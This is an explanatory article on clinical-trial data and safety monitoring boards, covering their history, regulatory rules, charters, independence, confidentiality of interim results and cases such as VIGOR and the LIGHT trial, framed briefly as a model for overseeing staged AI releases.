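# Data and safety monitoring boards and stopping rules as a model for AI oversight

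## What a monitoring board is and how boards came about

A data and safety monitoring board, often called a data monitoring committee, is a small group of independent experts that reviews the results of a clinical trial while the trial is running. Its members have no other part in the trial. The board is often the only group that sees how patients on each treatment are doing. After each review, it recommends that the sponsor (the company, agency or institution that starts the trial and takes responsibility for it) continue, change or stop the trial.

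The arrangement is relevant to AI because a developer that releases a system to successively larger groups of users is in much the same position as a trial sponsor. Evidence of harm builds up as the release proceeds, and the company with the most to gain from continuing usually holds that evidence. Clinical researchers have had about sixty years to work out how to handle this, and much of what they learned concerns the details of the arrangement.

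### One trial and one meeting

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new drug for severe pneumonia saves lives. It plans to enrol 4,400 hospital patients, all of whom will receive the usual care. A computer randomly assigns each patient to receive either the drug or a placebo, an inactive substitute, as well. This randomisation is meant to make the two groups alike in everything except the drug, apart from luck. The placebo patients are the control group, whose results show what would have happened without the drug. The trial is also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. Blinding prevents hopes about the drug from affecting how doctors treat patients or record their progress. The endpoint, the outcome used to judge the drug, is death within 30 days.

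The company expects 12% of the control group to die and hopes the drug will reduce this to 9%. Even a useless drug will show some difference between the groups, because a few more of the sickest patients will end up in one group by chance. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. People often misread it as the probability that the drug does nothing. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Concluding that there is an effect when there is none is a type I error, and the 0.05 threshold, called alpha, limits the risk of that error to 5% for a single analysis. Power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if the drug has a real effect of a stated size. With 2,200 patients in each group, this trial has about 90% power to detect a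 fall from 12% to 9%.

Halfway through, when 2,200 patients have completed their 30 days, the board meets. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, describes the usual format. In an open session the sponsor's staff and some of the trial's doctors join the board to discuss recruitment, dropouts and the quality of the data. They then leave. In the closed session only the board members remain, with the statistician who prepared the interim analysis, a comparison of the groups made before data collection is complete. In the imagined trial the two sets of figures might look like this:

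| | Both groups together | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients followed for 30 days | 2,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Deaths | 233 (10.6%) | 132 (12.0%) | 101 (9.2%) |
| Serious bleeding | 45 (2.0%) | 14 (1.3%) | 31 (2.8%) |
| Who sees the figures | Sponsor and board | Board only | Board only |

The sponsor can learn very little from the first column. A death rate of 10.6% is about what it would expect if the drug worked as hoped, since the average of 12% and 9% is 10.5%, but also if the drug did nothing and the patients were slightly less ill than planned. The other two columns are unblinded data, meaning results separated by treatment group. FDA treats them as unblinded even when the groups are labeled only A and B, because anyone who sees a gap between them can guess which group got the drug.

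Group B is the drug group. Its patients are dying less often but bleeding more often, and a board that saw only the bleeding could easily make the wrong recommendation, so the FDA wants boards to see results on both benefit and safety. The p-value for the difference in deaths is about 0.03. Most readers would call the drug a success if this were the trial's only analysis, but the board will look at the data several times, and each time a large difference could appear by chance. Boards therefore ask for much stronger evidence at an interim analysis than at the end. This board decides that the evidence is promising but not yet strong enough.

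It tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed, which according to the FDA is the most common outcome of an interim review. The board could instead have recommended excluding patients prone to bleeding, lowering the dose, or warning current and future participants of the new risk through the consent form. It could have asked the sponsor to suspend enrolment until some uncertainty cleared up. Or it could have recommended ending the trial because of harm, clear benefit, or futility (the judgement that the trial is very unlikely to show benefit if it runs to its end). The board only makes recommendations, and the sponsor makes the final decision.

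A monitoring board sees a trial's results by treatment group and judges whether they are a reason to change or stop the trial. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, generally does not see those results. It decides whether a trial is acceptable before it begins and keeps that approval under review.

### The conflict a board has to manage

If the imagined trial continues to the end, another 1,100 patients will enter the control group. If the drug really does cut mortality from 12% to 9%, about 33 of them will die who would have lived had they received it. Current participants and those about to join therefore have a strong interest in stopping early.

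Future patients, by contrast, need the answer to be right. If the gap in deaths is due to chance and the gap in bleeding is not, stopping early would put a useless drug into general use and cause roughly 1,500 additional cases of serious bleeding for every 100,000 patients treated, without any benefit. Stopping halfway also leaves doctors with half the planned information about side effects. The interests of the two groups partly overlap, since many participants volunteer partly to help later patients, and a trial that ends without a credible answer has exposed them to risk for little purpose. Still, no stopping point serves everyone. FDA describes the safety of participants and the integrity of the trial as together the board's main priority, and offers no formula for trading one against the other.

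The usual ethical justification for randomising patients is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A doctor who knew that the drug worked could not in good conscience leave a patient's treatment to chance. Interim results weaken this justification, because uncertainty shrinks as data come in. In the imagined trial, the doctors are still uncertain at the halfway point only because nobody has told them about the 132 and the 101. The board members have seen both numbers and probably lean towards the drug.

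One reply comes from the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman, who argued in 1987 that the uncertainty that matters is the expert medical community's, not any individual's. On this view, which Freedman called clinical equipoise, a board member may have a hunch and still let randomisation continue, so long as the evidence would not yet persuade informed colleagues who disagree. This seems a reasonable account of what boards do in practice, but it does not fully answer the objection. Those colleagues are not allowed to see the data, so the board has to guess how they would react, and the participants have to trust that guess. This is part of the case for an independent board, since participants have little reason to trust a guess made by a company with a financial stake in the result.

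### Origins in publicly funded trials

Boards first appeared in large government-funded trials, mostly of treatments meant to prevent death or major illness. FDA dates them to the early 1960s. Fischer (2020) traces the concept to 1950 in *Das Data Monitoring Committee*, a study from Germany's federal drug regulator. The two dates probably reflect different definitions of a board, since informal review of incoming results is older than any committee with a written mandate.

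The formal version came from a group of outside advisers to the US National Heart Institute, led by the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg. Their May 1967 report, now known as the Greenberg report, circulated for two decades before a journal published it in 1988. According to FDA's summary of the reasoning, someone had to monitor the accumulating data to keep participants safe, but the people who designed and ran a trial could not be expected to interpret the data with full objectivity and should not see unblinded results at all. The advisers concluded that experts from outside the trial should monitor the data.

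The Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling in 1966, was among the first trials to work along these lines. It tested five drug regimens against placebo in more than 8,000 men who had survived a heart attack, with advice from an outside policy board. Three of the five drug arms ended early, as Fischer notes, because of signs of harm or the lack of any prospect of benefit. Two of these arms tested different doses of oestrogen, and the third tested dextrothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. At several early reviews, men on a fourth drug, clofibrate, seemed to be dying less often than men on placebo. The trial continued, and by the end the two death rates were almost the same. If the trial had stopped at one of those early reviews, doctors would have been given a false result that carried the authority of a very large trial.

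The University Group Diabetes Program began in 1961 to find out whether controlling blood sugar prevents diabetes from damaging blood vessels. One of its treatments was tolbutamide, a widely prescribed pill. By 1969 the investigators had counted 26 deaths from heart and circulatory causes among 204 patients on tolbutamide, compared with 10 among 205 on placebo, and they stopped the tolbutamide arm. The trial had no independent board, so the investigators reviewed the deaths and made the decision themselves.

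Many diabetes specialists rejected the finding, and the dispute lasted more than a decade and reached the courts. Some of the criticism had merit. The investigators had set out to study complications of diabetes and had not expected a drug to raise mortality. The tolbutamide group also happened to start with somewhat more patients with heart trouble. And the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which deaths one counts. A simple comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.005 for deaths from heart and circulatory causes, but about 0.17 for deaths from all causes (30 against 21), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A committee of statisticians from the Biometric Society, an international scientific association, re-examined the data and in 1975 judged the evidence of harm moderately strong but not conclusive. FDA did not settle on a warning for the drug's label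 until 1984.

An independent board, with no stake in the trial, could have judged the results against limits that everyone had agreed in advance. Critics would then have found it harder to argue that the investigators had picked their endpoint after seeing the results. The board would not have changed the number of deaths, and it might well have reached the same decision.

### From public funders to industry

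In 1979 a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, recommended that every clinical trial provide for data and safety monitoring, though it expected the lead investigator to do the monitoring in many cases. NIH (1998) reaffirmed that position. Its policy requires every trial that NIH supports or conducts to have monitoring in proportion to its risk, size and complexity, and requires a board for trials at more than one site if the treatment carries potential risk to participants. In *Further Guidance on a Data and Safety Monitoring* (2000), NIH told investigators to submit a monitoring plan before starting even the small, early trials known as phase I and phase II.

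Drug companies began using monitoring boards in the 1990s, at first mainly for trials where patients risked death or serious illness. FDA links this to new statistical methods that let companies plan interim analyses without raising the overall rate of false positives. To use those methods, a company needed someone outside it to review the interim results.

The best figures on how common boards are come from Germany. Fischer counted 4,152 boards in 14,135 drug trials between August 2004 and April 2020, or about 29%. Commercial sponsors accounted for about four in five of them. Where the records gave the trial's phase, just over half of the boards were in phase III, the large trials on which approval usually depends. The data come from sponsors' applications. Fischer reports that sponsors sometimes listed committees that were not independent, though assessors would normally have them correct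 this. Many of the trials without a board would have been too small or too short for one to be much use.

### What the rules require today

US regulations require a sponsor to set up a board only for emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, such as a trial in people who arrive at hospital unconscious. In other trials FDA only makes recommendations. It strongly recommends a board where participants risk death or serious illness, and it also sees value in one where doctors have little experience with a type of treatment or where participants are especially vulnerable, such as newborns. It is more doubtful about boards for short trials, which may finish before a board can usefully meet. If a sponsor considers a board critical to safety in such a trial, FDA suggests building in pauses, for instance before each increase in dose, so that the board has time to act.

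FDA published a draft of the guidance now in effect, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*, in 2001 and completed it in March 2006. The February 2024 draft is meant to replace it and takes account of several changes since 2006: more boards in trials of modest size, longer and more detailed charters (the written rules under which a board works), and single boards that oversee a whole programme of trials for one product. In July 2026 FDA still listed the 2024 text as a draft, not for implementation.

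Funders can be stricter than regulators, because they can attach conditions to their money. The NIH policy of 1998 does this. For example, NINR's *The National Institute of Nursing Research Policy for Data and Safety Monitoring* (2026) makes the nursing institute's monitoring rules part of the terms of every award that includes a clinical trial. On November 2, 2026, NIH published a draft revision of its 1998 policy that would extend monitoring from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports, according to *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, a summary from CITI Program, a research-ethics training organisation. Almost two-thirds of that research is studies other than trials. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan, based on an assessment of its risks, before any work with participants begins. Comments are due by January 6, 2027.

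The main international text is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. It covers trials whose results a company intends to submit to regulators. ICH adopted the current revision in January 2025 and issued a consolidated version in June 2026. Under the guideline, a sponsor may choose to establish a board. The European Union has had its own guideline on boards since 2006, and Japan's regulator also has one. In Germany, according to Fischer, a trial that uses a board cannot win approval without a substantial charter explaining how the board will work.

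## Appointing the board and writing its charter

Most sponsors can run a trial without a board, so they must first decide whether the trial needs one. The decision depends largely on the kind of harm the treatment might cause. Some reactions are so distinctive that a single case suggests the drug caused it. FDA gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction, which the sponsor's own safety staff may be able to spot. Heart attacks in older patients are harder to interpret because some would happen anyway. A doctor looking at one patient cannot tell whether the drug was responsible, so someone has to compare the rates in the two groups to detect the harm.

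The drug company Merck had no board for a trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The investigators did not know which patients were taking the drug or see the side effects reported across the whole trial. The Merck staff who had access to both kinds of information saw no safety problem. Yet across this trial and a similar one, 34 of 1,069 patients on rofecoxib died, compared with 12 of 1,078 on placebo. Researchers quoted by Medical Xpress (2008) judged that a board would have stopped the trial early. They said this in hindsight, but a board would at least have been able to compare deaths in the two groups.

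### Choosing the members

The sponsor usually appoints the board, sometimes together with the trial's steering committee. That committee helps run the trial and consists of investigators and outside experts, usually including sponsor staff. FDA does not specify how many members a board should have. *HALT-IT*, a trial of a drug for bleeding in the gut, had a board of five: two clinical experts, two statisticians and a specialist in trials. FDA asks for doctors who know the disease and a statistician who knows the methods the trial will use. It also wants some members who have served on boards before and some who know FDA's requirements, and says the chair typically needs both kinds of experience. It suggests adding an ethicist for unusually risky trials.

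The board's statistician is a voting member and does not prepare the interim report, because someone on the board has to be able to question it. In the imagined pneumonia trial, a board of only doctors might have taken the halfway p-value of 0.03 as proof that the drug worked.

Some boards include a patient. *PROCalcitonin-based algorithm for antibiotic use in Acute Pancreatitis (PROCAP)*, the protocol of a trial in people with an inflamed pancreas, gives the board a chair, a statistician and a patient advocate. FDA's 2024 draft guidance makes no recommendation on patient members. According to *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024), the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked FDA to add one, pointing out that the 2006 guidance had covered the subject. The case for including patients seems good, particularly in medically serious trials,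 since they can judge which side effects they would accept in return for a benefit.

Qualified board members are scarce, a point that PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, made when it asked FDA for more flexible rules. At five members each, the 4,152 boards in Fischer's German count would have had more than 20,000 seats. The number of individuals was certainly lower, because many of the trials ran in several countries and the same people often serve on more than one board.

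Training could enlarge the pool of potential board members. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership founded by FDA and Duke University, surveyed people involved with boards and held focus groups. Its 2017 recommendations included more training and chances to learn from experienced members. FDA strongly encourages sponsors to consider what training new members need before their first meeting, since serving on a board differs from being an investigator.

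### Independence from the company that pays

The sponsor chooses the board's members, pays them and decides whether to reappoint them, yet the board needs to be independent of the sponsor above all. FDA accepts this arrangement but tries to protect the board's independence by saying that members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee for serving.

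FDA expects a board's independence to help the sponsor too. If another company publishes worrying results for a similar drug halfway through the trial, a sponsor that has not seen its own interim results can change the trial without being accused of reacting to its own data. A sponsor also gains little from a board that regulators and doctors do not trust. Sponsors therefore have incentives to appoint good people, although these are weaker when a company fears what a good board might find.

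FDA warns that too narrow and rigid a definition of independence may exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. A heart specialist who has spent twenty years studying blood thinners, for example, has probably worked with several of the companies that make them. FDA's answer is to let sponsor staff and investigators share what they know with the board, within set limits on which data they see, which sessions they attend and what they discuss. This helps a board whose members know less about the treatment, but the sponsor still picks the members.

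FDA also worries about intellectual conflicts. People known to hold strong views on the treatments in a trial are usually not suitable, because they may not read the results objectively. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, objected that some fields, such as rare diseases, have few experts, and argued that disclosure can matter as much as exclusion. The objection has merit, because most experts have some opinion about treatments in their own field, and opinions are harder to define and declare than shareholdings. A workable rule might exclude people who have publicly committed to one answer and ask everyone else to declare their views.

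### The VIGOR board

Merck appointed a board for VIGOR, a trial published in 2000 that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The trial showed, as Merck had hoped, that rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems. In June 2006 the US broadcaster National Public Radio (NPR) reported on how the five-member board had worked. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a post on the blog Health Care Renewal, quotes that report at length.

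The board saw the gap in heart problems between the two groups of patients widen as the trial went on. By November 1, 1999, according to NPR, 79 of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. If the drugs had been equally safe, a gap that large would have occurred by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible.

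The board later told NPR that it could not determine whether rofecoxib was harming the heart, naproxen was protecting it by making blood less likely to clot, or both. VIGOR had no placebo group to settle the question. Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, replied that evidence for a protective effect was lacking. The explanation mattered a great deal to doctors whose patients might otherwise take no painkiller, but less to the people in the trial, who were taking one drug or the other and whose hearts were at greater risk on rofecoxib either way. The board had to weigh that risk against the smaller number of stomach problems on rofecoxib.

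NPR also reported several ties to Merck:

- The chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when Weinblatt took the post.
- Another member, David Bjorkman, at first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board, then found records of talks he had given for the company in the summer of 1999.
- A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.
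- After the board's last meeting, while some patients were still taking their drugs, Weinblatt signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day.

Weinblatt replied that he had always used his independent medical judgment and that the board had finished its task before he joined the advisory board. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence had not stifled discussion.

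Accounts differ on who set the cut-off date for the analysis the board requested. In NPR's account, Merck wanted to wait, and when Weinblatt insisted, it proposed counting only the heart problems reported up to a month before the trial ended. Weinblatt agreed. But Thomas Schnitzer, who co-wrote the published article on the trial, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the board itself had set the date. Because of the cut-off, the article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among rofecoxib patients. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen), a notice from the editors of the journal that published the trial, confirmed that all three were in the rofecoxib group.

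Furberg said the consulting contract could be seen as a payback for loyalty, and several experts told NPR that the board should have stopped the trial. Nothing in NPR's account shows that money changed anyone's decision, and the experts spoke after Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 because of heart attacks and strokes. The statistician Susan Ellenberg wrote in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) that the discovery of the chair's ties surely added to many people's doubts about the chair, "fairly or unfairly". A board without such ties might well have made the same decision, but its critics would then have had to argue about the evidence alone.

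FDA's 2024 draft would treat the shares and the paid talks as conflicts of interest and exclude the employee from the closed sessions. The consulting contract is harder to judge because FDA objects to ongoing financial relationships, and Weinblatt signed after the board's last meeting but before the trial was over. Whether that was acceptable depends on when a member's duties end, which a charter can specify.

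### What goes into the charter

Either the sponsor or the board can draft the charter, with the other's agreement. FDA wants every member to have agreed to it in writing before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter should set out the board's purpose, the questions it will address and the recommendations it can make. It should also bar the board from taking any part in redesigning the trial after seeing unblinded data. The table below condenses the elements FDA recommends as a minimum and gives the likely consequences of leaving each one out, inferred from that element's purpose.

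| Element | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing members, with reasons | The sponsor can pick sympathetic people without having to explain the choice |
| Which members vote | People argue about whose opinion counted after a close decision |
| Checks for financial and intellectual conflicts, including service on boards for competing products | Ties come to light after the trial, as they did with VIGOR |
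| Procedures for adding or removing members or disbanding the board, and for telling FDA | The sponsor can quietly replace a member who wants to stop |
| Frequency of meetings and conditions for calling extra ones | Harm builds up while the board waits for its next date |
| Who attends the open and closed sessions | Company staff hear the interim results |
| Who writes, stores and receives reports, and how to handle minutes | Nobody can later establish what the board knew |
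| Quorum, including the disciplines that must be present | The board makes a decision without its statistician |
| Schedule and basis of the interim analyses | Critics can claim that the board kept looking until it found a striking result |
| Planned safety analyses | Members argue over how to count a known risk after seeing the numbers |
| Who prepares and sees unblinded results, and how to keep them confidential | Investigators learn which treatment is ahead and change how they recruit or treat patients |

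Many trials use an older template, a model charter that the British research group DAMOCLES (Data Monitoring Committees: Lessons, Ethics, Statistics) published in *The Lancet* in 2005. The group had reviewed earlier research, surveyed trials and interviewed experienced board members. Its template covers several matters missing from FDA's minimum list: how members reach a decision, what happens if they disagree with each other or with the sponsor, who is legally liable, and what the board does after the trial.

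*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 real charters with the template. Charters are hard to obtain. The researchers asked the research teams behind 18 published Covid-19 trials for theirs and received four, and they found three others in court records. The sample is too small and mixed to show what is typical, but it shows which gaps occur in practice.

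DAMOCLES recommends that boards aim for consensus and vote only after a full discussion. This seems sensible, since a sponsor can more easily dismiss a three-to-two vote than a united recommendation. Five of the 13 charters took roughly this approach, and three relied on voting. Others had no rule for reaching a decision, though Eckstein and colleagues count four of these in one passage and two in another.

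Meeting schedules ranged from fixed points in the trial to "normally once per year". The schedule affects how much harm can build up between meetings. If the imagined pneumonia trial enrolled 200 patients a month, 600 of the 1,200 patients enrolled in six months would receive the drug. At the rates the board saw, about nine of those 600 would have a serious bleed that they would have avoided on placebo. With yearly meetings, about 18 would. A charter can reduce this risk by tying meetings to the number of patients or events, and by letting the chair call an extra meeting.

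All 13 boards were purely advisory. FDA allows a board to report to the steering committee instead of directly to the sponsor, and HALT-IT's board did so. According to Fischer, German boards report to the sponsor and contact the regulator or ethics committee only in exceptional cases, although both of those bodies must approve any trial changes based on a board's advice. Only three of the charters required the sponsor or trial leaders to respond within a set time. Two charters had a procedure for disputes with them, which matters because sponsors sometimes reject a board's advice. One provided for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the board disband but barred members from making its recommendation public.

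One company's charter was weaker still. It let the board see only data that did not identify the treatment groups, and gave it no right to ask for more. Such a board could not have seen the difference in heart problems in VIGOR. Eight of the charters did not cover the board's role after the trial, which left open the question that Weinblatt's contract raised.

Patients who suffer harm may also sue the board members who saw the evidence and let the trial continue. Ellenberg wrote in 2012 that neither companies nor governments had dealt with this risk adequately. An indemnity is a promise, usually from the sponsor, to cover a member's legal costs and any damages. DAMOCLES had already advised members to consider their liability before a trial begins, yet only one of the 13 charters expressly mentioned an indemnity from the sponsor. Without one, a careful expert has a good reason to decline a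 seat, and boards already have trouble filling seats.

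## Keeping interim results away from the sponsor

A board's independence is of little use if the sponsor can see the interim results anyway. FDA's 2024 draft therefore restricts results by treatment group to the board and the statisticians who prepare its reports. The same limit applies in trials where patients and doctors know who is getting which treatment. Each hospital then knows how its own patients are doing, but nobody outside the board sees the totals. A typical review has five steps:

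1. An independent statistician compares the treatment groups. FDA prefers someone from outside both the sponsor and the board, who takes no part in discussions about changing the trial.
2. The statistician writes a report in two parts. The open part pools all the patients, and the sponsor can pass it on to investigators and ethics committees. The closed part compares the groups and goes only to the board.
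3. The board discusses each part in the matching open or closed session.
4. The board keeps separate minutes for the two sessions. The board or the statistician's team holds all the records while the trial runs. FDA may ask for them afterwards, along with the data behind each interim analysis.
5. The board sends the sponsor a written recommendation. If it wants no changes, one sentence is enough. If it does want a change, it gives its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor should limit who sees those data, because it may reject the advice and continue the trial.

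A statistician who stays out of design discussions may not know the trial well enough to notice what matters in the data. FDA acknowledges this tension and leaves sponsors to find a balance.

Some trials go further and hide from the board which group is which. *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (Grant, Altman and colleagues, 2005), the full report of the DAMOCLES group, concluded that the disadvantages of this seem to outweigh the advantages. In the imagined pneumonia trial, for example, group B had fewer deaths and more bleeding. If B is the drug group, the drug is promising but has a side effect. If B is the placebo group, patients are dying more often on the drug, and the board may need to stop the trial.

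A sponsor can also learn the results indirectly. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a public funder, sponsored a trial of adding warfarin to aspirin for patients with diseased arteries in the limbs. While deciding whether to keep paying for it, the funder asked the board for the trial's conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumed true effect. It wanted the board to use the effect seen so far as the true effect. Calculated this way, conditional power at the halfway point of the pneumonia trial would be about 94%. If deaths had been equal in the two groups, it would have been below 1%. Anyone who knew the figure could work out roughly how well the drug was working.

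The board refused, and the trial's leaders backed it. They then asked other experienced trial researchers whether a board should release such figures on request, and more than two dozen replied that it should not. *Maintaining confidentiality of interim data to enhance trial integrity and credibility* (Fleming, Sharples and colleagues, 2008) cites this as evidence of consensus. But the replies show agreement only among people who run trials, who were always likely to favour secrecy.

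### How leaks damage a trial

When interim results get out, recruitment often suffers first. Doctors who hear that a treatment looks poor stop enrolling patients, and those who hear that it looks good may not want to leave their patients' treatment to chance. A trial at Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto tested radiation before surgery for rectal cancer and routinely gave its investigators the interim results. Survival looked the same in both groups, enrolment dwindled, and the trial ended with only 125 patients. Its investigators wrote that the lack of any trend "caused the study to die a natural death". Another research team then had to run a second trial to show convincingly that the radiation did not help.

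Leaks also affect patients who have already joined. In a trial of sorafenib for kidney cancer, placebo patients were allowed to switch to the drug after the release of interim results showing that it slowed tumour growth. The trial's main question was whether sorafenib helped patients live longer. By the end, the death rate was 12% lower in the sorafenib group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.146). Because so many placebo patients had taken the drug, nobody could tell how large the difference would otherwise have been. The patients who switched may well have been glad to, so this case is less clear-cut than the Toronto one.

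A sponsor that knows the results can also change what the trial measures. If it could choose the best-looking of five unrelated endpoints at the end of the trial, a useless drug would produce a p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time instead of 5%. Choosing halfway through raises the error rate less, but still raises it, because the data that guided the choice count again in the final analysis. FDA therefore wants changes prompted by another trial's findings to come from a sponsor or steering committee that has not seen the comparative results.

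Early results can also mislead doctors outside the trial. Several trials in the 1990s compared keyhole surgery for colon cancer with open surgery. The main worry was that cancer might return more often after keyhole surgery, and finding out would take years. Three of the trials published their short-term results first. One team warned surgeons not to offer the operation yet, but another wrote that long-term outcomes were likely to be similar, and an editorial in *The Lancet* suggested that keyhole surgery might be "the new gold standard". Fleming and colleagues report that its use outside trials then rose substantially, and they blame premature judgement. Premature judgement can explain at most part of the rise, since one of the trials had published reassuring long-term results in 2004.

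Green, Fleming and OʼFallon (1987) made the most direct comparison, between an organisation that ran cancer trials and restricted interim results to monitoring committees and one that ran them without such committees. The organisation without committees had more problems recruiting patients and reporting results. Fleming and colleagues add that some trials with early access to results closed because they could not enrol enough patients, and that some published early positive findings that later results contradicted.

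The comparison supports secrecy, but two organisations can differ in many ways besides their policy on interim data. The comparison also doesn't show that the committees had to be independent. The Southwest Oncology Group, a US network of cancer researchers, introduced committees in 1985 to fix documented problems in its trials. *Data monitoring committees for southwest oncology group clinical trials* (Green and Crowley, 1993) reports that those committees included the coordinators of the trial under review. Today's guidance would keep such people out of the closed session.

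### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested Contrave, a pill combining naltrexone and bupropion that Orexigen developed and sold for weight loss. The FDA had held back approval because the pill slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and two earlier weight-loss drugs had left the market after evidence that they harmed the heart. The agency asked for a placebo-controlled trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trial randomised 8,910 overweight or obese people at raised risk of heart disease.

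FDA set two limits on the hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the drug group divided by the rate in the other group. A ratio of 2 means twice the rate on the drug. After about a quarter of the planned 378 events, the trial had to rule out a ratio of 2.0, meaning that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably consistent with the data) had to be below 2.0. If it did, FDA could approve the pill while the trial continued. By the end, the trial had to rule out a ratio of 1.4.

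This design needed an exception to the usual secrecy because someone at Orexigen had to see the first results to apply for approval. The company, the board and the trial's academic leaders agreed that a small team would see them and then have no further role in the trial. Orexigen's business leaders were not supposed to know the results, and FDA agreed to keep them confidential.

In November 2013 the board gave the team the results, which were much better than the first limit required, with 59 events on placebo and 35 on the drug. FDA approved the pill in September 2014, but said publicly that far more people had seen the results than the application required. According to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, FDA said the results had spread widely within the company and to additional business partners. FDA ruled that the trial could no longer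 be used to meet the second limit, but encouraged Orexigen to finish it.

In March 2015 Orexigen disclosed the results in a patent and in a filing with the US financial regulator. The patent claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, and news reports presented the 41% reduction as a benefit of the pill. That month, statisticians completed the planned halfway analysis, in which most of the reduction had disappeared.

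| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on drug | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) | New events since the previous analysis, placebo and drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 (95%: 0.39 to 0.90) | 59 and 35 |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 (99.7%: 0.57 to 1.34) | 43 and 55 |
| 64%, when the trial ended | 124 | 119 | 0.95 (99.7%: 0.65 to 1.38) | 22 and 29 |

The later analyses use wider, 99.7% intervals to allow for repeated looks at the data. The last column shows that after the first analysis more events occurred on the drug than on placebo. Of the 24 cardiovascular deaths in the first analysis, 19 were on placebo and 5 on the drug. Twelve of the placebo deaths and one of the drug deaths were among patients who had already stopped taking their pills. A pill is unlikely to protect people who are no longer taking it, so chance probably produced much of the drug's early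 advantage.

On May 12, 2015 the academic leaders recommended ending the trial, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed. The leaders also released some of the halfway results, because they feared that doctors would prescribe the pill to protect patients' hearts. Steven Nissen, who chaired the steering committee, told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop but had no choice. That claim is debatable, because more than a third of the planned events were still to come, and doctors would have learned something from them even if FDA could not use them. But only 27% of patients on the drug and 17% on placebo were still taking their pills after two years, and the publicity could have distorted the rest of the trial.

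Nissen and colleagues do not conclude that the pill passed the second test, even though both later intervals lie below 1.4. The design reserved that test for the full 378 events and did not let the trial stop early for passing it. Because few people were taking their pills, the groups were also more alike, which can make a harmful drug look safe. Nissen and colleagues called for a new trial, which they expected to take at least three to four years. In October 2024, the review *Obesity Medications and Their Impact on Cardiovascular Health* still described the pill's effect on cardiovascular measures as uncertain.

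In the LIGHT study, the leak came from the company team that the plan allowed to see the interim results. A board can follow every rule and still lose control of the data if it has to share them with a sponsor that can profit from them. In an editorial quoted in AJMC's *Results and Lessons from the Abandoned LIGHT Study*, Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty warned that repeated breaches might force the FDA to require full safety trials before approval, which would make patients wait longer for new drugs.

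### The case for telling participants and doctors

Richard Lilford and colleagues argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2001 that interim results should be public. They said that keeping participants ignorant of them treats participants as a mere means to an end, which Kant's ethics forbids. Fleming and colleagues reply that unreliable results are not knowledge, so withholding them keeps nobody ignorant. They add that leaking interim results can defeat the purpose of participants who joined to help future patients.

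The first reply goes too far. The death counts halfway through the pneumonia trial, 132 against 101, are weak evidence, but a patient deciding whether to enrol might reasonably want to know them. Consent seems a better defence. People can agree in advance that a board will watch the results on their behalf and speak up only when the evidence justifies a change. The consent form then has to explain this clearly, and participants need good reason to trust the board.

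In 2005, Edward Korn and colleagues proposed a narrower exception: releasing data early from noninferiority trials, which test whether one treatment is no worse than another by more than a set margin. Fleming and colleagues respond with the example of a trial that compared two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine. The first two interim analyses would have shown zalcitabine to be inferior if read with ordinary 95% confidence intervals, but the final analysis did not.

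Boards sometimes release a little information when outside news threatens a trial. In July 1994 the drug company Syntex published a trial in which oral ganciclovir more than halved the rate of disease from cytomegalovirus, a dangerous infection in people with HIV. A similar trial was still running, and its interim results showed little effect. Its board feared that patients on placebo would start taking the drug. On its advice, patients, their doctors and ethics committees received letters saying that the results so far did not support Syntex's conclusions. The trial ran for another year and found no clear benefit.

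The letters gave only this general conclusion. At that point 9% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 7% on placebo, but by the end the figures were 34% and 40%. If the letters had included the deaths, they would have warned patients of a risk that did not appear in the final results.

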